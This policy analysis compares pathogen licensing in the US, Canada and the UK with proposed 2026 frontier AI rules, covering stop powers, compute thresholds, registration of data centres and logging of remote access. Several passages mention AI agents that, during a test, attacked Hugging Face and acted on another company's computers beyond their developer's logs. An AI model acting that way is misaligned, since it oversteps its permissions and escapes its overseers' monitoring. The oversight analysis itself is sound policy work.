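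As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside verification or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the three state laws as targets. The clause on verification also covers any requirement that a developer obtain registration, accreditation "or other approval" as a condition of developing or releasing a model. The Act would not create a developer licence and, on a natural reading, would stop states from creating one to deal with catastrophic risk.

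AI developers have also made proposals. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Anthropic went further and wrote a bill, which it had shared with members of Congress by early November. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) summarises the draft and traces some of its wording to California's AI laws. Developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators would review them regularly and would register with the Commerce Department. The summary mentions biology only as a source of danger.

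### Who could stop a model

Most of these designs depend on a power to stop a model, because an authority that can't refuse permission at the start needs a way to intervene later. They differ on who should hold that power. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a time-limited emergency order against a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could only ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. ARI's emergency orders would take effect at once but lapse within days unless the government went to court.

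The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. It was one of two bills introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but it might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and counts an incident only if it occurs outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

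The FRONTIER Act covers internal use. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define that phrase. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because it requires a risk of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would have had to base the case on what the agents might do next. This threshold is a more important difference from FSAP than which department issues the order, because FSAP can act against a laboratory for poor precautions without showing that a catastrophe is imminent.

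### The June 2026 order and the charge of de facto licensing

While Congress debated these bills, the executive branch began to influence releases without a new statute. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to Reddy, the order's third section requires national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyberattack and cyberdefence capabilities. A developer may then ask whether an unreleased model is covered, give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and help select "trusted partners" who receive the model early. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

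Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic withdrew both from the public. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given a broad launch the "green light". By August the administration had reportedly completed its voluntary framework but declined to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step creates one.

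Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum make similar criticisms. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, also calls the result a de facto licensing regime and considers federal legislation urgent. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) dislikes drug-style approval systems but prefers even those to the White House's approach, because a drug regulator has to decide on technical grounds through an established process, with due process for companies and congressional oversight.

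OpenAI didn't need a licence for GPT-5.6 in the strict sense, because no statute made the launch unlawful without approval. The company agreed to a request, though the practical effect was model approval. Export controls, by contrast, make certain transfers unlawful without the government's permission. The evidence that OpenAI complied out of fear of similar treatment is mostly the timing, but a company that had just watched a competitor lose its products would have had good reason to cooperate.

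Reddy thinks the order would have moved in this direction even without the export controls. The benchmark is secret, so a developer has to take part to find out whether its model is covered, and a say over who gets early access is commercially valuable. Developers may also join to head off stricter rules. Reddy also considers the opposite outcome, in which developers decline to take part and the framework becomes irrelevant, but thinks it unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

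Under FSAP, a laboratory can read the list of agents, the application form and the rules before it applies, and its certificate states what it may do. In the summer of 2026, the government gave AI developers no equivalent of these.

The FRONTIER Act would close part of this route. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. An official who gave another reason, such as keeping a model from foreign nationals, might still be able to use export law.

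### Legal objections

*Governing AI R&D* (2025) describes the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment as the likely grounds for lawsuits against AI regulation in the United States. It concludes that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers prepare for these challenges.

The free speech objection hardly arises for pathogens, because bacteria don't express ideas, but whether it applies to software is less clear. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software, including by posting it online. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that this requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, but it later withdrew the ruling for a rehearing that never settled the question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source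 code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

The case for protecting model weights as speech is weaker than for source code, because people don't read billions of numbers to learn what the author thinks. A court might treat weights as a machine rather than a text. But a rule requiring developers to get approval before publishing weights would resemble the encryption licence closely enough to invite a challenge. A licence to train a model or run it inside the company looks safer, because it regulates what the company does rather than what it publishes. Pathogen law, which governs possession and use, may therefore be easier to defend as a template than drug law, which governs release.

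Lighter rules also have constitutional problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report on their content policies, because those parts compelled speech. AI developers could bring a similar case against mandatory safety reports, though a report on whether a model helps people build weapons is more factual than one on how a company defines hate speech. The Center for American Progress has a more immediate concern, that officials with secret control over releases could demand changes to what a model says.

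Administrative law mainly limits what agencies can do with old statutes. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and they expect clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. An agency that announced a licensing system for AI under a general safety statute would probably lose in court. The FRONTIER Act avoids that problem by stating the powers explicitly, and it requires public notice and comment before the Commerce Department makes rules. It also limits early court review of emergency orders, but still lets courts hear claims that the orders system itself is unconstitutional. The Fourteenth Amendment restricts the states, so it matters most for laws like California's.

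The lack of statutory authority is the most direct objection to the events of June and July 2026. It applies more to the informal approval of releases than to the export controls, which at least had a body of law behind them. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI (Bullock et al., 2024), surveyed the statutes a president might use and placed the export regulations among the particularly promising ones. It put the select agent programme (FSAP) last on its list of "somewhat less promising" authorities.

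The low ranking makes sense because the 2002 Act lets the government list biological agents and toxins, and a trained model is neither. The programme could perhaps control how a registered laboratory uses AI in work with a select agent, but it couldn't require OpenAI to register just because one of its models can give detailed information about anthrax. Pathogen licensing could therefore be useful for AI only as a template for a new statute.

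### Where the laws and bills stood in December 2026

| Regime | Instrument | Who could refuse or stop the work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's plan | Developer licence, plus licences for data centres and modified models | National AI regulator | Campaign proposal |
| National AI Charter Act | Developer licence and model approval | Congress or a charter authority | Framework, not introduced |
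| FRONTIER Act | Verifier licence, register and stop power | Commerce Department, in an emergency | In House committee, under revision |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators and stop power | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Private draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Stop power | Department of Homeland Security | In House committee |
| ARI's blueprint | Government examination and stop power | Senior officials, then the courts | Advocacy proposal |
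| State laws | Published safety frameworks, with a register in New York | Nobody in advance | Enacted |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary access before release; model approval, according to critics | Nobody, on paper | In force |
| EU AI Act | Register and stop power | European Commission | In force |

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). These majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

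The FRONTIER Act is still changing. Obernolte told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a new version that would preserve state laws that are more protective. The full text was still not out ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If the new version passed, a state could presumably adopt the developer licence that the July text would have ruled out.

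Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before January, when he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus. He is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure. On 18 November, without waiting for Congress, California recommended safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

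The UK had no frontier AI statute, and the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill for one. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The British version of ControlAI's plan would make the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, a regulator with legal powers.

The EU has the strongest binding rules of the three. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes a compute threshold, and the Commission publishes a list of such models. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and demand that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it doesn't approve models in advance.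 The Act derives from European product safety law, and its resemblance to pathogen registration is incidental.

Even these rules may miss an event like the Hugging Face attack. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that a "serious incident" can include serious harm to property, but that "property" seems to mean physical objects, which the attack did not damage. The Commission has acknowledged in its guidelines that the definition, written for AI systems, fits frontier models poorly.

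## Deciding which work is covered: agent lists, risk assessment and compute thresholds

People need to be able to work out whether a licensing law applies to them. The US select agent programme (FSAP) uses a list, so a laboratory checks whether its organism is on it. Canada and the UK have lists too, but they also require laboratories to assess the risk of planned work, even if the organism is not listed. AI bills mostly use numerical thresholds, such as the amount of computation that went into a model or the amount of money a company spends. Some AI companies also classify their models by the capabilities the models show in tests.

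### What a list can and can't do

An agent list makes it easy for a laboratory to tell whether it must register. It must if it wants plague bacteria, for example, but not if it only studies the common cold. Inspectors also need less expertise than they would to judge the risk of each project. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a 2009 survey in which 41% of US biodefence researchers preferred the select agent rules to the government's biosafety handbook, which leaves more to a laboratory's judgement. They give the figure little weight because they couldn't find out what the other 59% thought. The handbook is also only advisory, so inspectors don't tell laboratories whether they have interpreted it correctly.

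The weakness of a list is that FSAP doesn't cover an organism until someone adds it. If a laboratory tried to make a mild, unlisted human virus spread more easily, FSAP would not regulate the work, because its rule on restricted experiments applies only to agents already on the list. All three former officials whom Anderson-Samways and Acharya interviewed agreed that the programme handles such risks badly. When the interviews took place in 2023, other federal policies covered some of this research, but only at institutions that received federal money.

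Updating the list more often wouldn't fix this, because the most worrying engineered organisms don't exist yet and informed experts can disagree about whether a particular experiment would produce one.

### Canada's Plan for Administrative Oversight

Canadian law requires a plan for managing biosafety and biosecurity risks for scientific research, but not for routine diagnosis or standardised industrial production. The health minister must determine that an applicant has such a plan before issuing a research licence. The requirement applies to research with any pathogen or toxin under the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *#DidYouKnow*. Laboratories decided for themselves what counted as research until the agency's *Scientific Research Policy for Human Pathogens and Toxins* (2021) clarified the definition.

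The official guidance, the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Plan for Administrative Oversight for Pathogens and Toxins in a Research Setting*, sets out ten elements. Several are about organisation, such as a commitment from senior management and a single contact person. Three concern how the institution identifies, assesses and controls risks, including those of "dual-use" research, which has legitimate purposes but could be misused to cause harm.

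A decision tree helps researchers recognise dual-use work. Researchers first determine whether they are creating, re-creating or modifying a pathogen. If so, they check whether it might acquire any of the listed hazards, such as greater virulence, easier transmission, a different range of hosts or resistance to treatment. If any applies, they consider whether the pathogen or the research information would threaten people, animals or national security if released. Researchers who aren't creating or modifying a pathogen, or who expect none of the hazards, must still consider whether anyone could misuse the data, methods or products.

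The laboratory with the mild virus would reach "dual-use" after answering three questions in the decision tree. It would then assess how someone could misuse the virus or the findings, how much skill and equipment that would take, and how bad the consequences could be, and plan precautions such as switching to a weakened strain. In practice, researchers may do this by filling in a form. Nipissing University's *Plan for Administrative Oversight Biosafety Program* (2026), for example, requires them to complete a risk assessment and permit application that includes the decision tree.

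The government mainly checks that an institution has a way of noticing dangerous research, and relies on the institution to use it. It won't issue a research licence without a plan, but the guidance says the plan's quality and completeness won't delay the licence, because officials will help applicants finish it. Researchers whose work could make a pathogen more dangerous must report this to the licence holder and the biological safety officer, so the report goes first to people within the institution.

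Only 0.2% of the laboratory work Canada regulates involves agents on its list of security sensitive biological agents, according to an estimate that Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite. A law limited to the list would therefore leave out almost all the work Canada now regulates, though most of that work is presumably fairly safe.

### Risk classes in the UK

The British rules on genetically modified organisms attach direct consequences to a laboratory's own assessment. HSE's *GMOs and the law*, from the Health and Safety Executive, describes assessing the risk of every project as the key requirement. The laboratory gives the modified organism a provisional level of risk, adjusts it for the surroundings and the planned activity, and chooses containment measures to match. It must also get competent advice before it starts. The containment level determines the class of the work, and the class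 determines how long the laboratory has to wait, as HSE's *What work with GMOs requires notification?* explains for microorganisms:

| Class | Risk | First project of this class | Later projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Start once HSE acknowledges the notice about the premises | No notice needed |
| 2 | Low | Notify, then wait 45 days in case HSE objects | Notify, then start once HSE acknowledges |
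| 3 and 4 | Moderate or high | Wait up to 90 days for consent | Wait up to 45 days for consent |

A laboratory that wrongly rates a class 3 project as class 2 doesn't need consent for it. HSE still receives a notice and can object, but it isn't notified of a later project that the laboratory wrongly puts in class 1. The rules also cover only genetic modification, and researchers can make a pathogen more dangerous in other ways. Anderson-Samways and Acharya infer that the UK had no specific rule for experiments that repeatedly pass a pathogen through a host. They still rate both the British and Canadian systems above FSAP for engineered organisms, and the Canadian one higher because it covers such work whatever the method.

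### Why FSAP kept its list

Several official reviews have considered moving FSAP away from a pure list. In 2010 a National Research Council committee examined whether regulators could predict an organism's danger from its gene sequence and regulate on that basis. The committee concluded that regulators couldn't make such predictions with enough certainty for decades, and perhaps for more than a century. The danger also depends on the host and environment, and on whether a treatment exists, which nobody can read from the organism's genes. The committee also warned that people who could predict danger from a sequence could use the same knowledge to design dangerous organisms.

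A federal committee returned to the problem in 2015, after a series of laboratory accidents, but recommended only that the CDC "explore the feasibility" of a risk-based approach. In its strategic plan for 2018 to 2021, FSAP promised to use such approaches, but only to decide which activities in already registered laboratories deserved the most attention. The plan did not address new engineered agents.

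Anderson-Samways and Acharya say it is unclear why there has been a lack of progress. Their main evidence is the impression of one interviewee, the senior laboratory official. She thought that inspectors and laboratory staff doubted they had the expertise to assess risks properly. CDC officials also worried about liability. If an accident happened under a checklist, they could say that the laboratory should have followed it, but they might have to answer for a risk they had personally judged acceptable. She thought interest in reform had grown between 2015 and 2020, but that the pandemic had "thrown that out the window", which Anderson-Samways and Acharya take to mean that it distracted the officials.

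The 2010 finding applies only partly to the Canadian approach, because the committee was asking about predictions from sequences alone, whereas a Canadian researcher also has to consider the experiment's purpose. Someone trying to make a virus more transmissible can answer the question on the form without predicting the result from a genetic sequence. The problem of expertise remains when results are accidental or researchers don't want to answer truthfully.

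### Compute thresholds

AI models can't be listed by species as pathogens can, so many legislators have chosen to count the operations used in training. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. In a simple case, this is as clear as a list, because a developer can work out before a training run whether it will cross the threshold.

But the number of operations is only a rough stand-in for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research finding connects 10^26 operations with catastrophic capabilities. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, used the number to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. O1-mini did better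 than many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Such models also improve when they get more computing time for each answer, which a count of training operations leaves out.

A law with a compute threshold must also specify whether the count includes failed runs that the developer restarts, or the computation used to produce artificial training data. If a model keeps learning after release, the law must also define when training ends. The FRONTIER Act expressly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, but it doesn't address these other questions.

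Better training methods cause a further problem, because they reduce the computation needed for a given capability. If the requirement falls r-fold each year, work that takes 10^26 operations today will take this many after t years:

10^26 ÷ r^t

If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that first required the threshold amount of 10^26 operations would require 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, after two years. If it falls sixfold each year, a developer could reach the same capability with 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, which is less than 3% of the computation that triggers the law.

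The threefold rate is close to the central estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and other colleagues, 2025) combined results from many tests and found somewhat higher rates.

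| Yearly fall | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |

The true range is probably wider than the table suggests. The 2024 estimate measures how well models up to 2023 predicted text, so it doesn't include recent gains from training models to reason. Nobody has measured the rate for a specific danger such as help with weapons. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed for a capability would fall well below the threshold within two years.

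The FRONTIER Act would make it hard to adjust the compute threshold as algorithms become more efficient. Under the House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, and must review every two years whether to raise it. The review must consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, although these are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to keep covering the same capabilities. By contrast, the US health and agriculture departments can add agents to their list as well as remove them.

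One argument for raising the threshold is that, as computing gets cheaper, more companies will pass 10^26, many of them with models that are no longer exceptional. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that regulators with few technical staff would then spend their time on the wrong models. But dangerous models can fall below the threshold even while ordinary ones exceed it, so moving it to fix one problem makes the other worse.

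### Company size

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company rather than the model, as in banking and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. The law might apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing, which would cover perhaps five to ten American firms. It could also address risks that aren't tied to any one model, such as the theft of secret training methods or sabotage by an employee.

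The FRONTIER Act combines this idea with a compute threshold. A company counts as a large frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The revenue and spending thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion for a very large developer, which would also need an independent verification organisation.

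Broadband Breakfast reports that the AI Kill Switch Act also uses two tests, both in dollars. Training the system must cost over $100 million at US cloud prices, and an operator that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A fixed cost threshold goes out of date even faster than a compute threshold, because cheaper chips and better algorithms both reduce the cost of reaching a given capability.

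A developer's size is a sensible guide to whether it can build the most capable models, and is easier to audit than a training run, but it is a poor guide to whether the developer holds something dangerous. Pathogen law ignores size for that reason. A small college with one vial of a select agent has to register just as a large company does.

### Tested capabilities and AI safety levels

A law could also apply once tests show that a model can do something dangerous. The clearest borrowing from biology is Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2023. It introduced AI safety levels loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels, which prescribe stricter laboratory precautions for more dangerous work. Level 2 covered models of that time. Level 3 required stronger protection against theft and misuse, and applied to models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse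 or showed limited abilities to act on their own.

Anthropic first applied level 3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It couldn't rule out that the model needed them, though it hadn't established this. A new version of the policy, centred on risk reports and safety roadmaps, took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version also dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't appear to have placed any model at level 4.

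Anthropic writes its AI Safety Levels, tests its own models against them and can change them, although the name suggests an official standard. The British system also starts with self-assessment, but the law sets out the classes and the Health and Safety Executive can refuse consent for the higher ones.

Capability tests have an advantage over the predictions that the 2010 committee rejected, because testers can give a finished model thousands of tasks, whereas scientists can't ethically infect people to see how well an engineered virus spreads. But these tests come after training, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. They add that much of the value of regulation at this stage comes from gathering evidence about such properties, and a law that applies only after someone has found them can't do that.

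Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that lawmakers start mostly with broad principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and add specific rules as knowledge improves. They assume that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed instructions, and concede that relying more on rules might be better if such assumptions are wrong. This approach would suit the present state of AI better than copying FSAP's list, which works because people already knew how dangerous anthrax was. Anderson-Samways and Acharya favour a mixture, as in Canada, with fixed requirements for known dangers and risk assessment for the rest.

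### Three difficult cases

Developers can make a small model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a large one, often on text the large model produced. Suppose the large model took 2 × 10^26 operations and the small one took 10^24. The FRONTIER Act counts changes to an earlier model, but the small model is a new set of weights, so it would probably fall well below the threshold. The company's safety framework must apply to each of its frontier models, so it wouldn't have to cover the small model, even if that model had learned dangerous information from the large one. Bacteria are easier to regulate in this respect, because a new culture grown from plague bacteria contains the same organism.

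A rule based on company size could cover the small model if the same company made it, but it would miss an outsider who trained a model on answers collected from the large one through an API. A Canadian-style assessment would directly address whether the new model has acquired a hazard, but only if the outsider had to do one. Canada brings such people under its rules by licensing nearly all research with human pathogens. The same approach to AI would cover everyone who trains a model, including students, and few inspectorates could oversee that many people.

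The FRONTIER Act covers only foundation models designed for general output, so a specialised model that only designs proteins or genomes might not be covered, however much computation went into it. A threshold based on company size may also miss such models, since universities build some of them.

Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues proposed a separate test in *AI and biosecurity* in 2024. It would cover models trained with more than about 10^26 operations on very large amounts of biological data, and models trained with less computation on especially sensitive data that few people can get, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its capacity to cause a pandemic. The sensitive-data criterion would matter more at first, because EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, one of the largest biological models of 2024, took only about 10^24 operations to train.

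The data criterion is in effect a new list, and like most lists it is clear but has gaps. The developers of Evo, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. They published the weights, and within weeks other scientists had trained the model further on viruses that infect humans. That family of viruses was harmless, but the case shows that checking the original data isn't enough. An assessment of the kind Canada requires would also have to cover later training. Bloomfield and colleagues want regulators to have some freedom to change the definition.

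A compute threshold works fairly well for a frontier model that a company uses only internally, because training triggers it whether or not the company releases the model. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to decide under their safety frameworks whether to use a model internally, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that they would have to report catastrophic risks from such use. But they would not have to publish a report on the model's capabilities until they deployed it. The Kill Switch Act would not cover an internal model, since it applies only to systems offered to others. A capability rule would work if the developer had to test the model before its own staff began using it.

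The revenue condition leaves a gap in the FRONTIER Act. A company that spent $10 billion on a model but had less than $50 million in revenue over three years wouldn't count as large. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework, an annual audit or an entry in the register.

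## Registering a place: laboratories, data centres and remote access

A certificate from the US select agent programme (FSAP) covers one physical location. This suits bacteria because anyone who wants to use or steal a tube of them has to enter the room where it is kept. A developer might train a frontier model at two sites and run it at twenty, while the engineers who control it work from home. A licensing authority would have to decide which of these places to register, or whether to register something else.

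### What a laboratory's registration records

The Federal Select Agent Program can trace an agent to a room and a scientist because its application form has a separate section for each room and each principal investigator. Rooms can share a section only if every answer is the same for all of them. The institution also reports how quickly guards or police would arrive and who works after hours.

For Tier 1 agents, the rules in the eCFR require at least three physical barriers that each delay an intruder. The last barrier may admit only people with federal approval. Guards or police must be able to reach the first barrier within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must delay an intruder until they arrive. In any registered laboratory, cleaners and repair workers without approval must be escorted constantly if they could reach the agents, and freezers must be secure. A laboratory may replace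 the escorts or the freezer security with other measures that protect at least as well.

The laboratory also keeps a log of everyone who enters, with the date, time and any escort. Its inventory lists the strain, source and freezer of each agent in long-term storage, and the name of anyone who takes it out or puts it back. The laboratory must audit the inventory when it moves a collection, when a principal investigator arrives or leaves, and after a theft or loss.

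Canada also licenses places. The Canada Gazette's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2014), the government's draft of the current rules, proposed a risk-based licensing scheme for facilities. Under earlier plans from the Public Health Agency of Canada, laboratories with pathogens in the two highest risk groups would have had to report the quantity, concentration, location and use of each. They would also have had to submit a site security plan and pass an inspection before getting a licence. The regulations now in force, Justice Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2015), tie a person's security clearance to a particular facility or part of one.

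Under one licence condition published by Justice Canada, a person who discovers an unlisted pathogen that the licence doesn't cover must tell the biological safety officer without delay and store it safely. Within 30 days, the person must destroy it or send it to a facility that may hold it. A similar rule could suit AI developers, because they save many intermediate versions of a model during training and could easily forget one in a backup.

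### How a transfer works

Before one laboratory can send a select agent to another, both must complete a form and FSAP must authorise the shipment. The recipient must already be registered for that agent. The authorisation lapses after 30 days, or immediately if the facts it was based on change, for example if the recipient's certificate is changed.

Someone with federal approval packs the agent. The sender enters the number of vials or other items and their volume or weight on CDC's *Request to Transfer Select Agents and Toxins* form, puts a copy in the parcel and sends another to the Federal Select Agent Program. The programme discourages labels that identify the contents, and considers the parcel "lost in the crowd" until the intended recipient takes possession. A scientist who carries the agent by hand needs the same authorisation.

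Under CDC instructions, the recipient's responsible official signs the form and returns it within two business days. If the parcel is more than 48 hours late, the recipient must notify the programme immediately. Because the sender and recipient both report on the shipment, officials can compare their accounts.

### Why counting vials doesn't work

An inventory of vials is an unreliable way to detect theft. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) points out that a thief could take an undetectable amount from a vial, leaving the count unchanged, and grow a large volume within hours or a day. The council's committee therefore thought that counting vials created false security, and recommended recording which agents a laboratory has, where they are, who has access to them and when. It would have kept counts for shipments, and for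 toxins, which can't replicate.

The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) did not adopt this advice in full. Under its *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins*, inspectors may still have containers opened for a vial-by-vial count. The inventory also covers only long-term storage, so it leaves out many cultures in current use, which the committee wanted laboratories to account for too.

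Model weights, like pathogens, are hard to count reliably, since a thief can copy them and leave the original untouched. Pathogen regulation has always handled this problem by controlling rooms and who may enter them. An AI regulator could also do without a reliable count of copies if it could control access equally well.

### What an AI developer would register

**The headquarters** is the easiest place to register and the least useful. Officials could deliver an order there and read the company's safety plans, but the model weights may be on machines hundreds of miles away. FSAP wouldn't accept the address of a university's administration building in place of the laboratory's.

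The data centre most resembles a laboratory because it has walls, guards and equipment that is hard to move. But a large commercial data centre may serve thousands of customers, and its operator often knows how much computing they use without knowing what they compute. Physical presence also matters less than in a laboratory, because an engineer in another country can copy a model's weights remotely, while a technician replacing a faulty machine on site may have no way to read them.

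A rented cluster is a group of machines that a cloud provider reserves for one customer. The customer may rent a different group next month, and software may move the work to other machines when one fails. FSAP's rules would require approval before each change of location, which is impossible when the move is automatic. A regulator could instead register the customer's account and its security settings, and require approval only when those change.

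**The storage that holds the weights** corresponds to a pathogen laboratory's freezer. Registering it is better than registering the headquarters, but leaves the same gap as FSAP's inventory, because every group of machines that runs the model also holds the weights in memory.

None of these is enough on its own. A registration would have to name the company and list the sites and providers that hold its weights, with enough detail for an inspector to find each one.

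### Training at several sites

A register of individual sites can miss training that is spread across several data centres, as it was for Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023. The US government's first attempt at such a register, in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second. But the order counted machines as a cluster only if they were in the same data centre.

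Suppose a company had two sites, each capable of 0.9 × 10^20 operations per second. Neither would have been reportable. Together they could perform the 10^26 operations that many AI bills use as a threshold in:

10^26 ÷ (1.8 × 10^20) ≈ 556,000 seconds

That is 6.4 days at full speed, or about 16 days at 40% of the machines' theoretical maximum. The order separately required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, so an honest company would have reported this run. But officials could not have used the register of clusters to check, because it would have been blank. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

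ControlAI's proposed compute licence would apply from 10^17 operations per second, a thousandth of that level. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 per second in the number format usually used for training, so a site with about 100 of them would need a licence. Splitting a training run among sites too small to need a licence would be very awkward, which is an argument for setting the limit this low even though it covers many small sites.

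### Staff and agents who work remotely

A scientist has to be in the laboratory to culture plague bacteria, so a log of who entered covers nearly everyone who could have taken some. AI engineers routinely control training from elsewhere, so a data centre's entry log would leave them out. The equivalent record for AI is a log of every account that connects to the machines, including what it read and copied.

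That log also needs to include AI agents. A developer may give an agent an account so that it can write software or run experiments, and the agent can then access a system without entering the building. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also acted on another company's computers, where their developer kept no log. An authority would need to control agents' connections out of the registered system as carefully as their connections into it.

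FSAP already has rules on network and file access, but they cover only supporting systems, whereas such rules would be central to licensing an AI developer. Laboratories must isolate the computers that manage their security from outside networks, or restrict connections to authorised users. They must also remove a person's access to relevant files when their job changes.

### Copies in many regions, run by someone else

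Developers often have cloud providers run their models near customers. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for running models, each developer has a separate account in every region where the service operates. Amazon runs these accounts and copies the developer's software into them, and the developer cannot access them.

FSAP's rules apply to whoever possesses an agent, regardless of who owns it, so a laboratory that stores another university's plague bacteria needs its own registration. By the same reasoning, a cloud provider with a usable copy of a frontier model would need one too. The case is harder if the provider holds only encrypted weights and the developer keeps the keys. An authority would probably want to register both the provider and the developer, since neither could run the model alone.

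Having many regions need not make registration much harder. A provider that uses the same security arrangements everywhere could describe them once and list the sites, much as a laboratory can describe identical rooms in one section of FSAP's form. An inspector would still have to check that the sites were identical.

### Duties on cloud providers

Some proposals would rely on cloud providers for information about their customers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Operators would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's machines and to log the IP address and time of each connection. These logs would have resembled a laboratory's entry log, but they would have identified the customer and not necessarily the individual engineer.

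US export law might also come to cover remote use. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control foreign access to restricted chips over the internet. At present, a company that can't legally import a chip may be able to rent one in another country. The bill treats access as equivalent to possession, which is also the sensible approach for a licence. However, it would control who uses American hardware without regulating how safely they use it.

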